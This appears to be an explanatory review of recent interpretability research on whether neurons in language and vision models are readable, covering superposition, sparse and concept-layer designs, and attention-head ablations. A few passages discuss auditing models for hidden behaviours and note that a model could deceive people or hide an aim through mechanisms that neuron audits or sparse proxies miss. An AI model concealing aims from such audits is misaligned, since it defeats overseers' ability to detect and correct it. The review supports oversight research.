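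*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* (2020) notes that InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation, which keeps activations at a steady scale during training, and Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each parameter. Some of its early neurons looked messy, which the guide attributed to a training signal that reached the early layers poorly. InceptionV1 also has no residual stream. Leiphone lists ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design, among the modern architectures in which more than 99% of last-layer neurons are readable. Since such designs combine several improvements, the comparison doesn't show which one a developer should keep to make neurons readable.

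Cammarata also tried to force superposition. He took a layer of InceptionV1 with 480 neurons, many of which detect curves, cut it to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a network combines unrelated features when it has too few neurons, the 10 neurons should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features. Leiphone reports that all 10 were interpretable and detected broader features than before. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

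This test only weakly distinguishes the two accounts, because both predict roughly what he found. Almost every photograph contains curves and edges, and the toy models predict that a network will not overlap features that are nearly always present. A layer that represents rare things, such as breeds of dog or makes of car, would have been a harder test.

### Neurons that grow branches

Many neurons in improved networks still respond to seemingly unrelated things. Cammarata explains most of them by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one narrow meaning and repeatedly extends to things close to what it already covers. One neuron in a language model began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An example in Leiphone's account begins with rapeseed flowers, spreads to yellow things, round things and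 dogs in flower fields, and ends at broccoli.

An imaginative person can connect rapeseed to almost anything in four steps, so the existence of a path is poor evidence that the network followed it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases in which standard interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. This objection applies less to Cammarata, because he watched neurons change during training. If "diy" appears before "do it yourself" at successive checkpoints, the order is a fact about the network. It would also help to shuffle the final meanings among neurons and see how often people find equally good paths between meanings that never shared a neuron.

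The argument Bricken and colleagues used to rule out perfectly clean neurons supports Cammarata's picture. In their example of one on-off neuron and four features, each with its own next token, the model does best when two features share the neuron, no matter which two. But suppose A and B are followed by the same token, while C and D still have their own. The average loss is then ½ × ln 2, or 0.35, if the neuron is on for A and B, and 0.69 if it is on for A and C. A network with too few neurons can therefore lower its loss by grouping features that call for similar predictions. Strictly speaking, such a neuron still has two meanings, but the pairing isn't arbitrary.

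A neuron can be hard to use even when the way it developed makes sense. If a monitor shows that the rapeseed neuron is active, the researcher has to look at other neurons to tell whether the input contains a flower or a vegetable.

### Human tests on newer image models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) provides the best evidence that newer networks are not easier to read. Participants saw images that strongly activate a unit and images that activate it as little as possible, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. If people choose correctly, the unit responds to a pattern they can understand. The study collected more than 130,000 answers on 767 units in nine models.

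None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the latest generation seemed harder. Neither model size nor training set size made a difference. The researchers concluded that modern models were giving up interpretability for accuracy.

On scale, this agrees with Cammarata, who found networks about equally legible over a 300-fold range. On design, the two results point in opposite directions, and weak visualisation tools can't be the whole explanation, since Zimmermann and colleagues used real photographs as well as synthetic images. The results may differ because Zimmermann's team took units from throughout the networks, whereas the largest change Cammarata found was in the last layer. The team's nine models also varied in training data and much else, while he changed only the architecture. And someone can pass the team's test by noticing a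 rough resemblance between pictures, without being able to say what the unit does.

Cammarata's improved InceptionV1 could be tested the same way. An experiment with about 85 units per network, and participants who don't know which version they are looking at, would take little work and would show whether outside judges also find the jump from almost none to 99%.

### Readable by whose standard?

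Cammarata makes the same claim about language models. After preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, his team put the share of "neuron poles" that do a single main job at about 90%, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% do two jobs that belong together, and the team did not yet understand 2–4%. He reports similar results for models of up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. He contrasts these figures with two from 2023, and the SoLU study supplies one more:

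| Study | Model | How the researchers judged a neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | Ordinary GELU models of up to 40 layers | A person looks for one rule behind the strongest activations, in a minute or two | 35% pass |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 writes an explanation, which must predict the neuron's activity | About 1.7% pass on the most generous measure |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer model | A person scores the neuron on a rubric from 0 to 14 | The median neuron scores 0 |
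| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Preliminary audits count the main jobs of each pole | About 90% have one |

The 35% and 1.7% results are both for ordinary GELU transformers, yet they differ by a factor of 20. So how researchers judge a neuron can matter as much as the model it belongs to, and the rise to 90% does not necessarily mean that neurons have changed. Cammarata accepts much of this, writing that the share depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single thing. He says he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

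OpenAI's study, which Cammarata started, shows how a tool can make neurons look hard to interpret. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, then had to predict the neuron's activity on new text from that explanation alone. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Scores were lower for larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. Sparser activation functions raised the scores but made the models worse at predicting text.

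A low score on this test can mean that the neuron responds to several unrelated things, that GPT-4 missed the pattern, or that it found the pattern and simulated it badly. Cammarata gives an example of a missed pattern. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to several unrelated things until his team realised that it often fires when the word "boat" is about to come. Their tool had covered only the preceding text. The trend with model size that OpenAI found in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that larger models have more tangled neurons.

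### The two poles of a SwiGLU neuron

The word "pole" hides a change in what researchers count. In GPT-2, a neuron takes one number from the residual stream and passes it through GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17. Such a neuron is either active or nearly silent. Qwen3-32B, like most current models, uses SwiGLU, in which each neuron takes two numbers from the stream, a gate g and an up-projection u:

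activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g · sigmoid(g)

SiLU is much like GELU, so a negative gate nearly closes the neuron. When the gate is open, the up-projection sets the size and the sign:

| Gate g | Up-projection u | SiLU(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the stream. A strongly negative activation adds a large multiple of −w, which can affect later layers quite differently, so Cammarata's team examines the two signs separately. Counting each sign separately also makes the 90% figure easier to reach than it would be for whole neurons. If one neuron responded to cats when positive and to cars when negative, an older study would have called it polysemantic, but here it counts as two clean poles. If poles were independent,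 about 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole, and many of those would still have two jobs in all.

Counting this way is reasonable, since researchers can tell from the sign which function the neuron is performing. But it leaves open whether SwiGLU made neurons more readable or only gave researchers a natural way to split them. Finding out would require training the same model with GELU and with SwiGLU, the kind of comparison Elhage and colleagues made for SoLU.

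### Goodfire's tests on a current model

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has expert layers. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested three things that would have to be true if neurons are a useful unit of study.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues first tested whether weak activations matter. At each token they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. This is better evidence than the SoLU study had, because that study left the weak activations unexamined. However, the loss is an average over ordinary text, so it could barely rise even if the model needed some of the removed activations in unusual situations.

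Next they asked how many roles each neuron plays. They traced which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Sorting by cause and effect is a sounder method than judging whether a set of texts looks alike, and they used random directions as a baseline. They also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

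Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

- *Detection.* Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- *Simulation.* The team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have undone.
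- *Writing.* From the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score overstates how good the description is, because random text seldom has anything to do with Colorado and even a vague description would do well. Passages about Utah would have made a harder comparison. Simulation is the most demanding of the three tests, because the description has to predict the activation strength at each token and the predicted activations have to work inside the model. The writing test shows that a description captures what activates the neuron most strongly, but not what else activates it.

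This applies mainly to activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where neurons have most of their effect. The more strongly a neuron fired, the better the team could describe it.

### More neurons per token in larger models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token. In all four families of models without expert layers, the share fell with size while the number rose:

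| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons that matter for one token rose. Reading them all, at a minute each, would take a person about 230 hours for the smallest Gemma 3 and well over two working years for the largest. Reporting only the share would make the larger models look cleaner.

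The group also found Goodfire's figure of 7.8% too favorable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had left alone the expert that is active for every token. When that expert's neurons are counted, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%. In two other models with expert layers, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens by a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, and thinks the result may differ there.

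All of this is compatible with the claim that single neurons have clear meanings, which the group plans to test separately, but it limits how much that claim would help us understand a whole model. A larger model may have more legible parts and still be harder to understand, because more of them are active at once.

### Small circuits made of neurons

A particular behaviour can depend on a small number of neurons, though. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a study led from the non-profit Transluce, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", not "do". The researchers scored every neuron by its estimated effect on the choice, kept the top-scoring ones, and set all the others to their average values. If the model's preference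 for the right verb is 4 normally, 0 with every neuron at its average, and 3.8 with only the kept neurons working, the faithfulness of the circuit they form is 3.8/4, or 95%.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and switching off those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, even though sparse autoencoders were developed because people thought neurons were too tangled for this kind of analysis.

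Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders largely because of the baseline and the scoring method. Many researchers had used the output of the MLP layer as their baseline, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. That output has no privileged basis, and circuits built from it were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons themselves. The usual scoring method was also noisy, and a better one closed the remaining gap. This is good evidence for Cammarata's complaint about tools, and it came from a different organisation. Verb agreement is an easy task, but the researchers also found small sets of neurons for the steps of a harder one, going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They could change the model's answer by steering these neurons.

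Sparse circuits need not consist of readable neurons. Work from Anthropic's fellows programme bears more directly on whether neurons are readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it adds the name "John" to the residual stream.

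A neuron always adds the same vector, varying only in size and sign, so a neuron that represented two unrelated features should add a little of both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which is hard to reconcile with heavy superposition in neurons. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represent related concepts, so the fact is spread across many neurons but still interpretable.

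In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tried using neurons for safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons did respectably on Nanda's pragmatic test, which is about this kind of usefulness, without any extra training.

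### Replies from other researchers

The essay drew extravagant praise, but several established researchers objected. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, quotes or paraphrases three of them. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he also thinks the essay stretches the word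 "readable" too far.

Potts's remark is less fair now than it was in October, before the November papers. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things, much as a person can know nearly every word in a contract and not understand what it commits them to. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

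Goodfire sells interpretability, so it gains if people believe that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about acquiring or partnering with it, and that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. However, Cammarata is withdrawing a conclusion that helped make his name. The results from Transluce and from Anthropic's fellows deserve more weight because neither group shares Goodfire's commercial stake in the claim.

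### If the essay is right, and if it is wrong

If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years building tools to untangle networks partly because of how an image model from 2014 happened to train. The findings about its neurons, and the pessimism they inspired, would not apply to later models. Researchers would then do better to start with neurons in current models than with neurons in old ones. SoLU would have addressed a problem that later designs partly fixed by accident, and the recovery in its performance would need another explanation, perhaps the corrected scale of the activations. Developers would also have reason to check whether neurons stay readable when they change a design, because if changes meant only to help training can make neurons readable, a later change could accidentally undo that. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects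 at least some of Goodfire's work to transfer to the leading labs' models, but notes that nobody outside those labs can tell whether the techniques work on unpublished architectures.

If he is wrong, the descriptions are accurate for the strongest activations but miss features that the model spreads thinly over many neurons. An auditor who checked every neuron with a worrying label and found them all inactive might then clear a model whose hidden aim had no dedicated neuron.

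The evidence so far supports his view of how useful neurons are in current language models. Support is much weaker for the claim that superposition never explained the tangled neurons in older ones, and it's still unclear whether the models improved or only the tools did. Researchers could test this by running Goodfire's audit unchanged on GPT-2 small and Pythia. If those models also scored around 90%, the old tools were at fault, and researchers could return to small models with better tools. If they scored far lower, the models have changed, and GPT-2's neurons are a poor guide to those of a model trained in 2026.

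## Training models so that they are easier to read

Even if most neurons in current models have one main function, as Cammarata argues, a researcher still has to follow the connections between them. Each neuron in GPT-2 small takes input from, and adds to, all 768 numbers in the residual stream, so no short list covers what it depends on or affects. SoLU changed the neurons but not these connections. Later designs limit the connections, limit the number of neurons used for each token, or make the last step of the computation go through named concepts. These designs differ widely in their drawbacks and in how large a model anyone has tried them on.

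### Fewer connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The architecture is close to GPT-2's, but after each update the training procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The model starts out dense, with nearly all its weights nonzero, and the number allowed to be nonzero falls over the first half of training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as having many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. Spreading a concept over many neurons uses up connections, so the limit encourages the model to keep each concept in one place.

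The models learned to write Python, and the researchers tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answer a typical probability of about 86%, holding everything outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

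The circuit for closing a string is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between these components and the rest of the network.

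A second circuit determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. But this average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens and only 0.02 over 100, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the dense models count brackets in a similar way.

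Both circuits were among three that the researchers picked because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

When the researchers widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank. But they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, which may be a problem for models trained on trillions of tokens.

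Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. Better methods could remove some of this waste, such as the many neurons that go dead during training. The rest of the gap comes from hardware. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in units built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in its other units. If the nonzero weights are scattered, nearly all of the fast units' operations are multiplications by zero. Gao and colleagues conclude that models of this kind can never match the efficiency of dense ones.

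### Small circuits that mislead

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits for matching a pronoun to a name and for a simplified version of the IOI task. The advantage was smaller for telling questions from statements, and only some of the models showed it. Drori also found that the circuits often did not describe what the full model was doing.

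In one test he asked for a circuit that does an absurd task, predicting "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. A model would not learn this from the stories. The pruning procedure still found a circuit of about 30 nodes (single neurons or channels) that gave the requested word a typical probability above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used the IOI task, with pruning examples in which the two characters always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by using the wrong name and choosing the other pronoun. The full model can't have been relying on this shortcut, because it was right 81% of the time when both characters had the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and they were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

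Part of the cause is LayerNorm's rescaling, as it was with SoLU. Removing most of a model shrinks the vector that reaches the last LayerNorm, which then scales up whatever is left. A few nodes that each contribute a little to the right answer can therefore seem to produce it without the rest of the model. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

Drori blames the pruning procedure for all this, not sparse training. He also set the removed nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. But the 16-fold figure comes from the same kind of pruning, and Drori wants to know whether it would hold under a better procedure. Until someone tests this, circuit size is a doubtful measure of how well anyone understands the model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse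 Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives separate evidence for sparse training. It reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

### Experts of a single neuron

The experts in current models are MLPs with many neurons each. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to one neuron and removes its activation function. For an input z, the layer computes

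output = Σ gᵢ · (aᵢ · z) · bᵢ

The sum includes only the neurons the router chooses, eight in each of several parallel channels. Neuron i multiplies its output vector bᵢ by the dot product of z with its input vector aᵢ and by the router's weight gᵢ, then adds the result to the sum. To choose among a million neurons, the router computes two lists of 1,000 scores and searches for the best pairs, so a larger pool adds little computation. In the largest models, the layer uses fewer than one in a thousand of its parameters for any one token.

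A layer without an activation function would normally be a single linear map, but here the choice of neurons depends on the input, which supplies enough nonlinearity. Schug tried adding three activation functions back to a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and each made it worse. The best of them raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token, from 18.2 to 20.6, so the version without an activation function gave the correct token about 13% more probability.

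Schug also compared five kinds of layer at four compute budgets, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. His design performed better than ordinary MLP layers and was competitive with existing expert layers, so in this comparison readability did not reduce performance. However, he matched the layers on arithmetic operations rather than running time. Current chips are better suited to dense computation, so his design could take longer, and cost a developer more, than an ordinary MLP layer with the same number of operations.

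The evidence on readability comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on stories for young children. Once the router has set its weights, the layer applies a linear map to the token, and the list of chosen neurons with their weights identifies that map. Schug looked for tokens with similar lists. Characters' names had similar lists, and the list for "dog" resembled those for other animals, but the nearest matches for "wore" were distant and had no apparent relation to it. He then swapped lists between prompts such as "The turtle was" and the same prompt with another noun, to see whether the model would switch to the other noun's adjective. The swap had a moderate effect, stronger at the noun than at "was", so the model seems to retrieve the fact as soon as it reaches the noun.

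These are sensible first tests, but activations in an ordinary model would probably form similar groups. The tests show that a researcher can analyse the layer without training a second network such as an SAE. It is still unclear whether the layer is easier to understand than a GELU layer, or whether any such advantage holds at 4 billion parameters.

### Constraints on one part of a model

Barez and colleagues conclude from SoLU that constraining one part of a network may leave the pressure towards superposition in place. The same concern applies to Schug's layer, which leaves attention and the residual stream free to hold overlapping features. Weight sparsity constrains the whole network, but this only partly solves the problem. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest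 that a little superposition may be worth having. If so, a global constraint can reduce the overlap but cannot remove it without some loss of performance.

Barez and colleagues describe two other designs. In attention-sparse training, a penalty makes each attention head attend to only a few tokens. When Draye and others applied it to an already trained language model, performance stayed close to the original, and diagrams of how the model's features influence one another became simpler, with fewer components in between. Because developers could apply this method to an existing model, it is easier to adopt than a design that requires training a new one. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace each weight with a learned curve, which a researcher can plot and sometimes turn into a formula. They take more compute to train than ordinary MLPs, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the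 size of a large language model.

### Named concepts at eight billion parameters

The largest recent attempt is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Between the last block and the step that scores the next token, the model has to rebuild its activation vector as a sum:

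h = k + u + ε

Here k combines named concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine", from a library of more than 33,000. The second part, u, combines concepts that the model developed without labels, and ε is the remainder. The scoring step is linear, so each token's score splits exactly into the same three parts. If "basil" scores 9, for example, 5 might come from "Mediterranean cuisine", 3 from unlabelled concepts and 1 from the remainder. To train the model, the company first had to build a system that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with concepts.

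Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer across three orders of magnitude of compute, and report a small gap in performance that did not grow. But their fitted curves don't reliably predict the gap in larger models. Extrapolated to unlimited compute, they give a loss of 1.86 for an ordinary next-token predictor and 1.19 for one with the concept layer, which would mean that the constraint makes the model better. The team attributes this to the library, which is the same size in every model. It makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and 4% of Steerling, so the smallest models do unusually badly and the improvement with size looks too steep.

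On its website, Guide Labs (2026) compares Steerling with six open models on seven benchmarks. Steerling averages 51.6, ahead of Llama 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), which used about twice as much compute. The company says Steerling beats models trained with comparable compute, but LLaDA 8B, which is in that group, averages 61.8, largely because it is far better at mathematics. The models also differ in training data, so the comparison can't isolate how much the concept layer lowers performance.

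The layer explains only the model's last step, and the transformer below it is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable. One of their measures, the share of each prediction that passes through concepts, rises with scale, but it includes unlabelled concepts. A model could therefore score near 100% even if most of its predictions came from concepts without a name.

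One reader of the *Steerling-8B* announcement objected on a forum that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable while the labelled concepts had no real effect on its decisions. The additive design partly answers this, because each concept's contribution enters the score, but it can't guarantee that the label is complete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender, so an auditor would see the correct contribution under a misleading label. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested interventions on Steerling and on an ordinary Qwen model, and concluded that mechanistic methods cannot correct language models' errors even when the relevant information is clearly present inside the model.

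Steerling is also the closest thing to a deployed model of this kind. In June 2026, Plant and Guo offered invited users a research preview of a version that follows instructions (*Introducing Clarity*, 2026). No model from a leading developer is known to use an architecture chosen to make the model easier to read.

### What developers would give up

An obvious objection is that developers will not accept a less capable model. Elhage and colleagues expected as much for SoLU without its extra LayerNorm, and Schug likewise observes that changes made for interpretability usually harm performance or scalability and so struggle to be adopted. The designs compare as follows:

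| Design | Reported cost | Largest model | Evidence that it is easier to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with extra LayerNorm | Almost none | About 50 billion parameters | More readable neurons in models of up to 40 layers; unclear at 64 |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits 16 times smaller on simple Python tasks |
| Single-neuron linear experts | None at equal compute | 4 billion parameters | Related tokens use similar circuits in a four-layer model |
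| Concept layer | Small gap in loss | 8 billion parameters | The last step splits into concepts, some of them named |

The two recent designs that need little extra compute either have little evidence of readability or explain only a small part of the model, while the one that exposes whole circuits needs far too much compute to be practical. Schug's result is the most promising answer to the objection, since a company might adopt his layer to save compute and get a more readable model too. But his largest training budget was about a 13,000th of Steerling's, and the layer's advantage may not hold at larger scales.

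OpenAI's researchers largely accept the objection. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a new model a downside, which his team tolerates because the resulting circuits are so clean. OpenAI suggests either finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. The second option would let developers deploy whichever models perform best.

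### Whether a readable model can stand in for a deployed one

That plan depends on the two models computing in similar ways, but a sparse model may solve the same problem differently. Gao and colleagues reply that transformers may learn the same basic circuit patterns whether they are sparse or dense. They want to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and use the patterns they find to guide what to look for in frontier models. As early support, they report that sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence, because rare words are hard for any model to predict, however it works. The bracket-counting failure is stronger evidence, because the researchers predicted it from a mechanism in the sparse model and then saw it in dense models.

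The researchers also trained a sparse model to match an existing dense model with four layers. They connected the two with "bridges", small networks that translate the activations of one model into those of the other before every attention and MLP layer. The sparse model and bridges were trained so that a computation could start in either model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with the dense model's usual output. The researchers then gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed one channel to the value it would have for a single quotation mark, then used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat a line ending in "return True" as if it ended in "while True", had a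 weaker effect.

This shows that a readable unit in one model can be used to find a usable direction in another, but not that the dense model computes that direction in the same way. A simple classifier trained on the dense model's activations might have found a similar direction without a sparse model. There is further reason to doubt that the computations match, because ordinary models of about a billion parameters solved multi-step tasks with different circuits even though they were all dense.

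A bridge to an entire frontier model would take far too much compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest training one on a narrow but important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. But the sparse model would then learn to imitate the large one only on examples that someone had thought to collect. If the large model deceived people in some other situation, it could use a mechanism that the sparse model never had to learn.

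## Shared attention heads and expert layers

Developers have changed the transformer substantially since GPT-2, mostly to make it cheaper to train and run. Two of these changes affect most current models. Grouped-query attention saves memory, and expert layers, also called a mixture of experts (MoE), save computation. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the top ten models with published designs in a public ranking all had expert layers at the time. Because developers adopted both changes for efficiency, the changes are a good test of Leventov's worry that ordinary engineering decisions can undo what researchers learned on older models. Some researchers think both changes instead made models easier to interpret.

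### How heads share keys and values

In multi-head attention (MHA), which GPT-2 and Pythia use, head i has its own queries, keys and values:

headᵢ = softmax(QᵢKᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ

Here d is the length of each query and key. In grouped-query attention (GQA), a layer has h query heads but only n sets of keys and values, so r = h/n query heads use each set:

headᵢ = softmax(QᵢK_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g is i/r rounded down

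Researchers call each shared set a key-value head. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads and two key-value heads in every layer. Query heads 0 to 5 use the first key-value head, and 6 to 11 use the second. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and GQA reduces the size of this stored data by a factor of r.

The heads in a group can attend to different tokens because their queries differ, but they share the same keys and values. An induction head needs keys that record the previous token, so in Qwen2.5-1.5B the five other heads in its group must use those keys too.

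A grouped-query attention model is mathematically a multi-head attention model in which some heads have identical key and value matrices. Researchers can therefore ablate or patch the output of one query head exactly as they would in GPT-2. They can also ablate a key-value head, which disables every query head that shares it.

### One ablation, seven heads

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use MHA, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. He ablated heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The tasks were IOI, induction on random tokens, and recalling one-word facts such as the capital of France. He ran the fact task twice, once with facts that every model in a family knew and once with facts that the model being tested knew. The last column below, which is not from the paper,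 gives the number of query heads that the Qwen2.5 ablations could have disabled.

| Task | Ablations in Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Ablations in Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) | Query heads disabled in Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 6, 7 |
| Induction | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 | up to 14, 36, 42 |
| Facts the whole family knows | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 6, 7 |
| Facts the particular model knows | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 6, 7 |

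Venkatesh concludes that attention matters more than size, and that large deployed models may be easier to analyse than people assume. But his ablations remove much more in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, because he set a head's values to zero, which in a GQA model disables every query head that shares them. The five highest-scoring IOI heads he lists for each model are consistent with this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B they are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer, all from one group, and the pattern is the same in the other two Qwen2.5 models. In the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, one ablation disables half the heads in a layer.

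The difference on IOI disappears when query heads are counted, since six or seven heads were disabled in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia. The same is true for induction only if the six ablations fell in different groups, in which case they disabled more heads than Venkatesh had to remove from the larger Pythia models. Factual recall still shows a large gap in every comparison except the one between Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on the facts each model knew. There, Pythia-6.9B needed four ablations, while a single ablation in Qwen2.5-7B disables seven heads.

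That row also counts against the claim that size matters less than architecture. Within Pythia, the number of ablations fell from 135 to 4 as the models grew. Differences in the questions may explain part of the drop, since the largest model knew 357 of the facts and the smallest only 91.

### Damage from the first layer

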